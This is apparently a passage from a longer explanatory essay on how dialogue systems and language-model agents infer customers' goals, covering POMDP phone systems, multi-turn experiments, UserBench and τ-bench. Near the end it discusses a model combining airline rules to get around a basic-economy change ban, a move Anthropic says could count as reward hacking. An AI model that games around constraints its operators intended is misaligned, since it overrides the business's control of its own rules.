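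Real callers were harder to serve. Carnegie Mellon University ran an automated line that answered questions about Pittsburgh's buses when the call centre was closed, and in the summer of 2010 it let competing systems take the calls. *Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010*, by Black, Burger and colleagues, counted a call as successful if the caller got correct bus times or was correctly told that there was no bus. One of the three systems was the university's own hand-coded design and the other two were POMDP-based, according to *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013).

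| System | Success, researchers calling | Success, real callers | Word error rate, real callers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded | 64.9% | 60.3% | 43.8% |
| POMDP-based, AT&T | 74.6% | 71.9% | 35.7% |
| POMDP-based, other | 89.4% | 64.6% | 42.5% |

Both newer systems did better than a service refined over five years, although the 4.3-point lead is within the margin of error. Young and colleagues add that the POMDP systems held up better on noisy calls, while the hand-coded system did slightly better on clear ones.

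The AT&T system's lead is harder to explain. Williams, who built it, reports in *An Empirical Evaluation of a Statistical Dialog System in Public Use* that it tracked a belief for each of four slots (route, stop, date and time) but chose its next step with a hand-written policy, so its success is not evidence for automatic planning. Belief tracking did not clearly help either. Over 4,085 answers, he compared the accuracy of the system's most likely value with that of the recogniser's top guess. Belief tracking raised accuracy for dates from 71.7% to 80.3% and for routes from 50.6% to 52.6%, but lowered it for stops from 59.3% to 55.7% and for times from 51.0% to 40.1%. Overall, it got 52 fewer answers right than the recogniser alone.

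Bugs in the code caused some of the damage, but the losses on stops came from how the system set its initial beliefs. It gave each place a starting probability proportional to the number of bus stops there. Downtown had 17 stops and the airport had one, so an airport trip started with a very low probability, though many callers wanted one. An airline's agent could make the same mistake by assuming that nearly everyone who asks for a later flight still wants to travel. Black and colleagues suggest a simpler reason for the AT&T system's success. It asked for one thing at a time, which probably made callers easier to understand.

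### Ten billion states

The voicemail problem has two states, so its belief is a single number, and a short calculation finds the best plan. The booking system for three cities has six possible trips. Multiplying those by nine records of what it has asked and confirmed, 18 things the caller may just have said, and two values for whether this is the first turn gives 1,944 states. Its belief is 1,944 probabilities, and a full plan must specify an action for every combination of them. Young and colleagues say that even a moderately sized real system can easily have more than ten billion states, and as many actions and observations. At that size a computer cannot list the transition probabilities, let alone find the best plan.

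Researchers worked around this in two ways. Some systems kept only a short list of the most likely goals and grouped the rest together. Others split the goal into slots and tracked each slot more or less separately, which meant ignoring some connections between them, such as the fact that most restaurants are in the centre of town. By 2010 such systems could run in real time. Companies also needed a guarantee that the system would never, for example, print a ticket before asking where the caller was leaving from, which rewards alone could not provide. Researchers found ways to combine hand-written business rules with automatic planning, but in 2013 Young and colleagues thought commercial use was "probably still some way off".

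Both shortcuts require knowing the possible goals in advance. A designer can list trips as combinations of cities and dates, but that list would not include goals like "I have to be at a wedding by Friday afternoon, whatever it costs" or "I'd like to get out of this trip". The belief update requires the probability that a customer with each goal would write "I need to move my flight to Friday", which nobody can estimate for unlisted goals. The rewards are also a problem because, as Young and colleagues point out, callers who are asked whether they got everything they wanted often say yes to be polite.

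### What a language model agent has in place of a belief

A language model can guess at goals that nobody listed, which removes the obstacle that stopped the telephone systems. But it usually doesn't keep an explicit belief about the user's goals. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) describes the common design, in which the model infers the situation again from the whole transcript of actions and observations each time it picks a step. Support agents work the same way, so any probabilities about the customer's goals exist only implicitly in the model's activations, unless the developer has the model write them down.

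*Belief-State Engine* (2026) argues that a transcript is a poor substitute for a belief state, because two transcripts that justify the same belief can lead the model to different actions. In the voicemail formula, hearing "save" and then "delete" gives the same belief, 0.586, as hearing them in the opposite order. A language model may treat the two conversations differently, and sometimes it will be right to, because a customer who says "delete" last may have changed their mind. The formula allows for that only if the designer has included a probability that the customer's wishes change.

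A model may also have the right information and fail to use it. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model gpt-oss-20b navigate a small grid with a key and a locked door. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the model's belief about its situation from its activations, and inferred from its moves which situations it valued. This let them measure how much value each move lost compared with the best move under the model's own belief, just as a voicemail system loses 0.58 by asking its one question instead of saving at once. The average loss fell from 0.467 when the model had to move immediately to 0.268 after it had reasoned, although its belief, as read by the probes, became less certain as it reasoned. In three failures they examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and then walked into it.

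These losses are rough estimates, since the inferred values predicted only 45% of the model's moves after reasoning, with four moves to choose from. A grid task is also very different from a conversation. But *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) found a similar gap in language, with models representing a speaker's intent more reliably than they act on it. Improving an agent's guesses about customers will therefore not be enough to make it ask.

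Some researchers have therefore brought back explicit beliefs. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) trains one model to keep a list of short claims about the situation, each with a probability in words, and another to choose actions based on that list instead of the full history. The forecasting agent in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) updates a written probability and a summary of the evidence at each step. The paper acknowledges that this is not Bayesian inference, since the model applies no formula and the written belief is only a scaffold for its working memory. *Value of Information* (2026) has a model estimate a traveller's preferences from earlier flight choices and write a multiple-choice question when the expected gain from asking outweighs the bother to the traveller.

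*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) introduces REVOIR, the method that follows the voicemail calculation most closely. A language model proposes several hypotheses about what the user wants and scores how well each fits the conversation. For each candidate question, it simulates how the user would answer under each hypothesis, revises the scores, and estimates how good the best action would then be. The agent asks only if the estimated improvement over acting at once is larger than a penalty for asking. Other methods pick the question that reduces uncertainty the most, regardless of what is at stake. On a test of planning household tasks to suit a user's preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth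 as many questions. When users could easily correct a wrong answer, it often chose to answer first and wait for the correction. Ordinary reasoning models did not adapt in this way, and they asked less at higher reasoning effort.

REVOIR looks only one step ahead, because it assumes that the agent will act as soon as it has an answer. With the voicemail figures, it would value asking at −0.83 and saving at −0.25, so it would save the message without asking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues accept the short horizon because exact planning is infeasible when goals and answers can be any piece of text. The short horizon should matter less in a chat window than on a bad phone line, where the agent can mishear "delete". But a typed answer can also leave the agent in doubt. If a customer says that a trip is for a wedding, the agent can do little with that answer until it also knows the time and the town.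 An agent that values only the first answer may therefore decide that the question isn't worth asking.

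## Requests revealed a piece at a time: two experiments with simulated users

Customers often answer only part of a question, or later add a fact that changes what their first message called for. In 2025, two teams used simulated users to test how well language models handle such requests. In one experiment, the user volunteers another fact in almost every message. In the other, the user mostly waits for a question and answers it with a hint.

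### A complete instruction, cut into pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, began with problems that models could already solve when given the whole instruction. In one school maths problem, Jay is making snowballs for a fight with his sister. He makes 20 an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the task is to find how long he needs to end up with 60. The team split this into five pieces. The first is only the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready, and each of the others adds one fact. A model that has the rate and the target but not the fact about melting will calculate three hours. The right answer is five, because 8 of each hour's 20 snowballs melt.

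A language model proposed how to split each request into pieces, and two of the researchers reviewed the splits. The first piece always gives the overall aim, and the rest can come in any order without changing the meaning.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, plays the user. It holds all the pieces and reveals at most one per message, choosing whichever best fits the conversation, so a model that asks about a detail will usually get it. Nobody tells the model under test that anything is missing. It can ask questions, discuss the problem or attempt an answer, and software grades every attempt. The conversation ends when the model answers correctly or the pieces run out, and the model's best attempt determines its score.

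The six tasks were writing Python functions, querying databases, calling software tools, solving school maths problems, captioning tables and summarising sets of documents. The team tested 15 models available in spring 2025, including GPT-4.1, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. On average the models scored 39% lower than when given the full instruction, and every model did worse on every task. On the tool-calling task, the nearest to customer service, the average score fell from 90% to 51%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 98% to 36%.

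When Laban and colleagues gave the models all the pieces at once, as a bulleted list, the models kept about 95% of their original performance, so the rewording did not cause the drop in performance.

In a smaller test, the team divided the same 31 instructions into two to eight pieces. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable with just two pieces, and dividing the instructions further made little difference. But translating a document that arrived two sentences at a time caused no real drop in performance, because each new pair of sentences leaves the earlier translation intact. A customer who asks for an extra bag and then for a receipt is similarly easy to help. It is harder when a customer mentions a wedding only after the agent has found a flight, because the new fact can change the whole answer.

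The team ran every problem ten times in each setting, then measured a model's ability by its 90th-percentile score and its unreliability by the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. When the instruction came in pieces, ability fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%. GPT-4.1 scored 82 at the 90th percentile and 68 at the 10th with the full instruction, compared with 71 and 24 when it came in pieces. A company that tries out a support bot a few times could easily see only the good runs.

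### Early guesses that stay in the conversation

The models tended to answer too soon. On the Python and maths tasks, conversations averaged 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the exchange and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. The models chose when to answer, so other differences between the conversations may explain some of the gap. Conversations on the other four tasks couldn't be compared in this way because the models usually attempted an answer straight away.

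A model that answers early has to fill in the missing facts with assumptions, and it tends to keep them when the real facts arrive. The models revised their earlier attempts rather than starting again. On three of the four tasks where the team measured length, each new attempt was longer than the last, and even the correct Python programs were 27% longer than those written from a full instruction. The models also gave uneven weight to what the user had told them. When documents for a summary arrived in batches, 20% of the citations in the eighth version were to the latest batch, and only 8% each to the second and third. Two of the 15 models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, were reasoning models, trained to work through intermediate steps before they reply. They did no better than the others. Their replies were 33% longer on average, and longer replies tend to contain more assumptions.

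Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute the diagnosis of unreliability. They blame a gap between what users mean and what models take their messages to mean, and report that a method aimed at that gap recovers much of the lost performance. Both sides accept that the models can solve the problems. But the remedies that Laban and colleagues tried suggest that misreading the user is only part of the trouble. These are average scores on the Python, database, tool and maths tasks:

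| What the model received | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The full instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces at once, as a list | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, repeating all earlier pieces each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then the whole list at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

In the last row, GPT-4o receives the same list that yields a score of 90.9 in a fresh conversation, along with a notice that its earlier answers were wrong, but it reaches only 76.6. The earlier conversation, including the model's own wrong answers, seems to lower the score. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) cites two findings that fit this. Researchers can sometimes delete all of a model's own turns from a conversation without making its replies worse, and models can often correct a mistake once someone tells them where it is, but struggle to without outside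 feedback.

Other simple remedies helped little. Adding a sentence to GPT-4o's instructions saying that the user might leave things out and that it could ask raised the average score by about one point. The sentence helped on Python but lowered the tool-calling score from 65 to 59. With the temperature (the setting for how random a model's wording is) at zero, good and bad runs still differed by about 30 points.

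Laban and colleagues advise users to ask the model to summarise everything they have requested, then take the summary to a new conversation. In *MT-OSC*, Singh, Tu and colleagues condense the chat history in the background, without the user having to ask. The developer of a support agent could similarly keep a running list of what the customer has said, separate from what the agent has assumed. Starting a new conversation works when the task is to write a Python function, but it doesn't undo the change if an agent has already moved a ticket on a wrong assumption.

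Training works better than prompting, at least for small models. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained each model, given a task in pieces, to imitate a copy of itself that was given the whole task. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters then reached 92–100% of their performance on full instructions.

Larger models have improved more slowly. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that Laban's team had repeated the six tasks with models from GPT-5 onward. The average drop in accuracy had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and to between 10% and 20% for some models on Python. A 33% drop is still large, but stronger models have come out since, so even that figure probably overstates the problem for the best agents of late 2026.

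*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (September 2026) uses a version of the test that is closer to a help-page bot, because the model also retrieves documents. Models attempted an answer in 44.2% of their turns and asked for clarification in 40.7%. They asked far more often than Su and Cardie found, perhaps because an opening like the one about Jay often can't be answered at all, while an ambiguous question usually has an answer under at least one interpretation.

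### A traveller who hints

In the second experiment, the model has to find the facts itself. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that Salesforce's research group released in July 2025, has models plan trips for simulated travellers. The travellers imitate three traits of human requests. People ask for things before they have fully worked out what they want (underspecification), their wishes emerge during the conversation (incrementality), and they soften or obscure what they mean for social or strategic reasons (indirectness).

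A traveller's first message gives the basics, such as a one-way flight and a hotel with dates, and asks for the cheapest option that suits. It leaves out two to four preferences for each booking, and the traveller only hints at them even when asked. Someone who wants a direct flight might say "I always keep my schedule packed tight" and mention liking routes that cut transit time. In one sample dialogue, the traveller says it is reassuring to know the car is well taken care of, and the model has to infer that the traveller wants a hotel with parking.

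At each turn the model can search a mock database, write to the traveller or recommend an option. The software sorts every message to the traveller into one of four types:

- If the message asks about a specific preference that the traveller has, the traveller hints at that preference.
- If it asks about something specific on which the traveller has no preference, the traveller says so and invites other questions.
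- If it asks something vague, such as whether the traveller has any preferences for the car, the reply is a request to be more specific.
- Anything else gets a short, neutral reply.

After three turns without a successful question, the traveller volunteers a preference chosen at random.

For each booking, the cheapest option that satisfies every preference scores 1.0, any other option that does so scores 0.8, and the rest score 0. A model that picks the cheapest suitable flight and a suitable but more expensive hotel therefore averages 0.9 for the trip. In the main setting, the model may recommend only one option per booking. In a second setting, it may recommend several, and only the best counts.

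The models, all from mid-2025 or earlier, did badly when they had one choice. On average their answers fitted all of the traveller's wishes only about 20% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 was the best questioner in this setting, and its questions drew out 26% of the preferences. The counts of preferences in this table are a little higher because they include the ones that travellers volunteered:

| Model | Score, one option | Preferences revealed | Score, several options | Preferences revealed |
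|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 27% | 0.71 | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.32 | 30% | 0.67 | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.31 | 34% | 0.61 | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.21 | 32% | 0.39 | 17% |

### When a guess costs nothing

GPT-4o more than doubled its score in the second setting while learning about half as much. Qian and colleagues conclude that the higher scores come more often from guessing or covering many options than from understanding the traveller.

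Of the 18 options for each booking, three satisfy every preference, ten break at least one, and five are absurd, such as a flight that takes 1,000 hours. A model that discarded the absurd options and picked one of the other 13 at random would score 0.20, and five of the eleven models scored lower than that when limited to a single choice. A model that picked five of the 13 at random would score 0.72 without asking the traveller anything. GPT-4o was not picking at random, since its recommendations included the cheapest suitable option 65% of the time, while five random picks would include it only 38% of the time. It may have favoured low prices, which the first message had asked for.

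Guessing is also sensible when wrong guesses carry no penalty. The voicemail system would have little reason to ask either if it were not penalised for wrong deletions, so GPT-4o's behaviour in the second setting is hard to fault. Its behaviour in the first setting is worse, because a recommendation there is final, yet its questions drew out only 24% of the preferences.

Uncovering more preferences did not guarantee a better choice either. Among the top three models, Claude Sonnet 4 uncovered the most preferences and scored the lowest in both settings. A model has to interpret each hint, keep track of it and check it against every option, and it can fail at any step. Scores fell as the number of preferences per booking rose, even when the number of bookings stayed the same.

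The benchmark's rules limit the share of preferences that a model can uncover. Each message draws out at most one preference, however many questions it contains, and the model has 20 turns. The hardest scenarios have three bookings with four preferences each. Even if every question drew out a preference, the 12 questions, three searches and three recommendations would take 18 turns, and the software makes every fifth search fail. In a sample dialogue, Claude Sonnet 4 asks about airlines, checked bags and amenities in one message, and the traveller calls this too vague, though a real customer would probably have answered all three.

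Real customers may be easier to help in other ways too. *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on training, found that its trained models could do even better with real people than with simulated ones, because people naturally offer guidance. *InfoPO* (2026), a paper on another training method, rewrote the traveller's instructions to aim for "clarity, not excessive subtlety".

The travel test in *AcCoRD* (2026) takes scenarios from UserBench and adds flexible preferences, preferences that no option can meet (so the traveller has to compromise), and preferences that the traveller forms only after seeing some piece of information. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the five models, satisfied 88% of the firm preferences that the traveller had left unstated, 61% of those that needed a compromise, and 65% of those that formed along the way. It got every preference right in only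 21% of trips, and GPT-5.1 did so in 6%, though a trip has about eleven preferences on average and missing one counts as failure.

*AcCoRD* also tested a prompt that makes the model state, before each step, whether it has an unresolved doubt to raise with the user. With this prompt, the weaker models asked so many questions that they ran out of turns, and DeepSeek-V3.2 finished 57% of trips instead of all of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sent the traveller 7.5 messages per trip, up from 4.5, but satisfied the same share of the unstated firm preferences, so it evidently did not use the extra messages to ask about the ones it was missing.

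### Waiting and asking

In the first experiment, a model that replied "go on" to every message would receive all the pieces and could then answer once. In UserBench, the same model would get one random hint every few turns. Customers sometimes add details unprompted and sometimes wait to be asked. Laban and colleagues cite a study in which people had to pass on a complete instruction through a chat window and conveyed all of it only 34% of the time. An agent cannot tell from the first message whether the customer will add more or is waiting to be asked, so it needs to hold off acting and ask about whatever is still missing.

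The two experiments call for different plans. When the instruction arrives in pieces, the unknowns are facts that the user will supply anyway, and no answer is final under the scoring. The agent needs a rule for deciding when it has enough facts, and it should solve the problem afresh whenever a new fact contradicts an assumption. In UserBench, the unknowns are preferences that only the traveller can reveal, and in the main setting the recommendation cannot be undone. The agent should therefore search first, because the options show which questions are worth a turn. If every affordable flight is direct, the agent has no reason to ask about layovers.

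Both experiments test how models handle missing details more than how they handle hidden purposes. Laban and colleagues state the user's true aim in the first piece of the request, and UserBench's travellers do want to travel. Neither includes anyone like the airline customer who asks for a later date but would prefer a refund. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) comes closer, with users who revise what they want during the conversation. The models in these tests also have no business rules to follow and no real records to change, and a language model plays every customer.

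The scoring in the first experiment is also more lenient than a business could be. It counts the best of several attempts, so a model that makes a wrong tool call on the second turn and the right one on the fifth gets full marks. If the first call had changed a non-refundable ticket, the correct call would have come too late. The 51% average on that task therefore likely overestimates how well those models would have done with write actions and no safeguards.

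## Airline and retail support in τ-bench

τ-bench tests AI agents on customer support tasks in which they can damage records and break rules, as they could at a real support desk. Sierra, which sells AI agents for customer service, released the benchmark in June 2024. The tau stands for "tool-agent-user". In each task, the model under test handles support for an imaginary online shop or airline, and a second language model plays the customer.

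### Records, business rules and a customer with instructions

The retail database holds 500 customers, 50 types of product and 1,000 orders. The airline database holds 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a successor to the original test, lists 13 tools for the retail agent and 12 for the airline agent. Seven of the retail tools and six of the airline tools write to the database.

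The agent also receives the business rules. In retail, it must first identify the customer by email address, or by name and zip code. Before any action that changes the database, it must list the details and get an explicit yes. It must refuse requests that break the rules, and may transfer the customer to a human agent only if its tools can't do what the customer needs.

The simulated user has a paragraph of instructions that the agent never sees. One customer, Ivan Hernandez, starts by asking when his order will arrive. If it hasn't shipped, he wants to remove an air purifier from it. If the shop can't do that, he wants to cancel the whole order, but only if the refund goes to a gift card. Under the shop's rules, the agent can only cancel whole orders, and refunds go to the original payment method. The agent should therefore check how he paid and tell him where the refund will go before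 it cancels the order.

When the conversation ends, software compares the database with the one the correct actions would have produced. For some tasks it also searches the agent's replies for particular facts, such as a price. The agent passes only if every check succeeds, so an agent that completes two of a customer's three requests scores zero.

### A return that rules out an exchange

In one retail task, a customer named Mei Davis is in debt. She wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only the return or only the exchange, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know the saving either way.

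The customer can return or exchange items from the order, but not both. The agent can make either change only while the order's status is "delivered". A return changes the status to "return requested" and an exchange changes it to "exchange requested", so whichever comes first rules out the other. The agent can't tell this from her message. It has to combine rules from separate parts of the document, or make the first change and find that the second fails.

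A successful conversation runs roughly like this:

1. The agent finds her account and the order.
2. It looks up every version of the pet bed and the chair, and picks the cheapest one in stock for each.
3. It works out both savings. Returning the bottle saves 54.04 and the two exchanges save 41.64.
4. It tells her that only one is possible and gives her both figures.
5. She chooses the return, the agent confirms the details, and she says yes.
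6. The agent returns the bottle and leaves the other items alone.

An agent that returned the bottle as soon as she asked would leave the database in the correct state by luck, but it would still fail because it would not have told her the second figure. An agent that started with the exchanges would cost her 12.40. At the start, the agent doesn't know how much each option would save her, but it can work that out from the database. It also doesn't know her preference, so it has to ask. The first write action cannot be undone, so the agent's plan has to include pricing an exchange it will never make.

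The shop's rules also allow the agent to call the exchange tool only once per order. If a customer exchanges a lamp and then remembers a kettle from the same order, the agent can no longer exchange the kettle. The agent must therefore ask whether the list of items to exchange is complete before calling the tool, since it can't look up in a database what the customer forgot to mention.

The airline tasks often require the agent to find a way to meet the customer's goal within the rules. For example, a customer with a basic economy ticket asks to fly on another day. The rules forbid changing the flights on such a ticket but allow any customer to cancel within 24 hours of booking, so the agent can cancel the ticket and book a new one. It should find a seat on the new date and quote the price before it cancels, because the customer may not be able to get the old ticket back.

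### A hidden goal with one right outcome

This scoring works only if each task has a single correct final database. Sierra's team drafted an instruction for each simulated customer, ran an agent on the task, looked for points where the conversation could reasonably have gone differently, and rewrote the instruction until only one outcome was possible. That is why the instructions for Davis and Hernandez include a fallback preference for each refusal.

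The customer's goal is therefore hidden from the agent but never ambiguous. A real customer told that she could either return the bottle or exchange the other two items might say she didn't know, or ask what the agent would do. The simulated customer answers from her instructions. τ-bench tests whether an agent can draw out a goal the customer can state and meet it within the rules. It does not test whether the agent would suspect a goal the customer hasn't thought to mention, as when an airline customer asks for a Friday flight but would rather have a refund.

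### Passing once and passing every time

A business needs an agent that succeeds every time a customer brings a given problem. τ-bench therefore reports pass^k, the chance that an agent completes a task in all of k trials. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k trials that contain only successes. The benchmark then averages it over all tasks.

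If an agent succeeds in 5 of 8 trials, its pass^1 is 5/8, or 0.63. There are 28 ways to choose two trials from eight, and 10 of them pick two successes, so its pass^2 is 10/28, or 0.36. Its pass^6 is zero because it succeeded only five times. Squaring 5/8 would give 0.39 for pass^2, but that method gives slightly high estimates on average, because random variation in a small number of trials inflates the square.

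Many other tests report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. That suits a programmer, who can run several attempts and keep one that works, but an airline can't cancel a customer's ticket several times and keep the best result.

The average also reflects how an agent's failures are spread across tasks. An agent that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^k of 50% for every k. An agent with a 50% chance of solving each task on every attempt also has a pass^1 of 50%, but its pass^8 is 0.4%.

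GPT-4o, the strongest model in Sierra's 2024 tests, had a pass^1 of about 61% on the retail tasks and 35% on the airline tasks. Its pass^8 on retail was below 25%. If every retail task had been equally hard for it, that figure would have been about 2%, so it must have handled some tasks dependably and failed others nearly every time. On the tasks in between, the same customer with the same problem could get either result. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that a single accuracy score does not show whether an agent is consistent, withstands small disturbances and fails in predictable ways.

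### What went wrong in 2024

Sierra's team read 36 retail conversations in which GPT-4o had failed. In more than half, the agent gave a tool the wrong details or told the customer something false, often because it had to compare many records and picked the wrong one. In a quarter, it made the wrong decision, usually by misapplying a rule. In the remaining fifth or so, it completed only some parts of a request. All three faults are possible in Mei Davis's task, since the agent has to compare product versions, notice that the rules conflict with her request and report both figures.

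The team also removed the business rules from the agent's instructions. GPT-4o lost only a few points on the retail tasks, where common sense is a fair guide to what a shop allows. It lost more than 20 points on the airline tasks, because an airline's rules on fares and baggage are hard to guess. GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, barely changed on the airline tasks, so it probably made little use of the rules when it had them.

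### Giving the agent room to think

In 2024, Sierra's team added a "think" function that the model could call to write down a thought, but it did not improve performance. A place to reason should help if agents fail because they act before checking the rules and records. The team suggested that models had not learned to reason in that way.

In March 2025, Anthropic tried the same idea with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tool's definition says that it obtains no new information and only adds the thought to a log. The programmer Willison, in *The "think" tool*, observed: "This tool does nothing at all." These were the results on the airline tasks:

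| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | pass^1 | pass^3 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither tool nor extended thinking | 0.332 | 0.148 | 0.100 |
| Extended thinking before each response | 0.412 | 0.232 | 0.160 |
| "Think" tool alone | 0.404 | 0.186 | 0.100 |
| "Think" tool with worked examples | 0.584 | 0.384 | 0.340 |

Anthropic's summary of the experiment gives slightly different pass^1 figures, 0.370 for the first row and 0.570 for the last, but the gain is large with either pair.

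The tool alone raised pass^1 by seven points but did not change pass^5. Adding a prompt with guidance on what to think about produced a larger gain that held up better over repeated trials. The prompt instructed the model to list the rules that applied to the request before acting, and its worked examples included steps such as adding bag fees to the ticket price and getting confirmation. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from a good written procedure for airline work, which a company could write for its own agents. On the easier retail tasks, the tool alone raised pass^1 from 0.783 to 0.812, while extended thinking scored 0.770, slightly below the baseline.

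Anthropic has since added a note recommending extended thinking over the separate tool in most cases, because extended thinking has improved. Reasoning models now have a clear advantage on these tasks. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, which announces a later version of the test, reports scores of about 85% for agents that reason before they reply and about 54% for agents that don't. Reasoning brought no such advantage in Laban and colleagues' experiment, probably because only the user had the missing facts. In τ-bench, the model has the rules and can look up most of the facts, so more reasoning can help.

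### Scores and faulty answer keys

Scores on τ-bench have risen a lot since 2024, but they come from several versions of the test. Researchers at Princeton University run the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which tests many agents under common conditions. An older HAL page, *TAU-bench Airline*, reports how 2025 models did on all 50 original airline tasks. Newer pages, such as *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, cover only 26 of them, because the other 24 have known faults. HAL's page on the full set, *Benchmark*, mentions wrong answer keys, contradictions with the business rules and ambiguous descriptions.

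Barres and colleagues re-verified both sets of tasks for their 2025 version. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many model providers, reports its own tests on its *τ²-Bench* page. The best recent retail figure is on *tau-bench Retail*, a page on the price-comparison site AnotherWrapper that collects published scores and is a weaker source.

| Tasks | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, original 50 | GPT-4o (2024) | 35% |
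| Airline, original 50 | o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56% |
| Airline, re-verified | GPT-4.1 | 56% |
| Airline, HAL's 26 | GPT-5.2 | 60.3% |
| Airline, HAL's 26 | GPT-5.5 | 79.5% |
| Airline, OpenRouter's runs, November 2026 | GPT-5.1 | 80.0% |
| Retail, original 115 | GPT-4o (2024) | 61% |
| Retail, re-verified | GPT-4.1 | 74% |
| Retail, published scores, August 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% |

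The rows do not form a single ranking. GPT-4.1 scored 36% on the original airline tasks in HAL's run and 56% on the re-verified ones. The simulated user and the surrounding software also changed, so the corrections may not explain all 20 points, but the gap is as large as many between model generations. GPT-5.1 scores higher in OpenRouter's runs than the newer GPT-5.2 does in HAL's. With 26 tasks, each one counts for nearly four points.

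OpenRouter uses τ-bench to detect problems with the providers running a model, not to rank models by ability. It considers the tasks easy enough for current models that a low score points to the provider. Sierra has since extended the benchmark to include customers who act on their own devices and a bank whose rules the agent must search for.

Finding the faults took several rounds. Barres and colleagues reorganised each customer's instructions into the reason for the call, what the customer knows and what they do not. They then ran each task with reviewers correcting transient mistakes so that the conversation could finish. Afterwards they checked for instructions with too little or too much detail, and for tasks with more than one solution. A team at Amazon audited the result and published its own corrected version. Sierra included many of Amazon's corrections in the latest release, along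 with others from the benchmark's users, including several from Anthropic. In December 2025, HAL removed one agent's results because the worked examples in the agent's prompt included tasks from the test.

These repairs make the scoring fairer, but each ambiguity they remove also takes the simulated customers further from real ones, who are often unclear.

### A route the answer key left out

One airline task shows how hard it is to limit a conversation to a single right outcome. A distressed customer with a basic economy ticket wants to fly two days later. The answer key lists a refusal as correct because the rules forbid changing flights on such a ticket. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (November 2025), the model used another rule, that "all reservations, including basic economy, can change cabin without changing the flights". It proposed upgrading the customer to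 economy or business first and then changing the flights, which the rules allow for those cabins, but the benchmark scored this as a failure.

There is a good case that the answer key is wrong, because the rules explicitly allow both steps. The customer gets to travel on the day they need, and the airline is paid for a better ticket. Refusing would also leave the customer believing nothing could be done, when the rules offered a way.

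The case for the answer key is that an airline sells basic economy cheaply because the customer can't change it. If anyone can upgrade and then change the flight, the ban becomes a fee, which the airline may not have intended. It may have allowed cabin upgrades for customers who wanted more legroom. An employee who notices the gap will use it occasionally, but an AI agent that talks to every customer could quickly make it standard practice. Anthropic calls the route legitimate but adds that, in other contexts, finding clever ways around intended constraints could count as reward hacking, in which a model games its rules or objectives.

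The argument for the customer is stronger in this case because the rule mentions basic economy by name and the customer pays for the flexibility. But only the airline knows what it intended. An agent that finds a combination of rules nobody planned for should at least report it to the business, and if the sums are large, it should hand the conversation over.

The route also needs careful planning, because if the later flight turns out to be full, the customer will have paid for a useless upgrade. Before upgrading, the agent should find the seats, quote the full price and get the customer's approval for both steps at once.

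τ-bench's scoring can't weigh any of this. A refusal leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that said no without reading the rules would pass the task, as would one that got confused and gave up. An agent that found the customer a legitimate way to travel fails.

### How well the simulated customers play their part

The simulated customers make mistakes too. Barres and colleagues had two people check each of 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the customer. The reviewers looked for places where the customer broke its instructions or said something unnatural, and noted whether each mistake made the task impossible.

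| Domain | Conversations | With any error | With an error that made the task impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Telephone support | 50 | 16% | 6% |

The telephone customers do better because they have a simulated phone to consult, which leaves them less to make up.

At these rates, a flawless airline agent would fail about one conversation in eight. If the errors were random, its pass^4 would be about 57%, so some of the inconsistency measured by pass^k may come from the customer. Retail scores above 90% suggest that such errors are now rarer, at least in the tests that produced those scores.

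The agent's success rate also depends on which model plays the customer. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on the retail tasks and changed only the customer model. The success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

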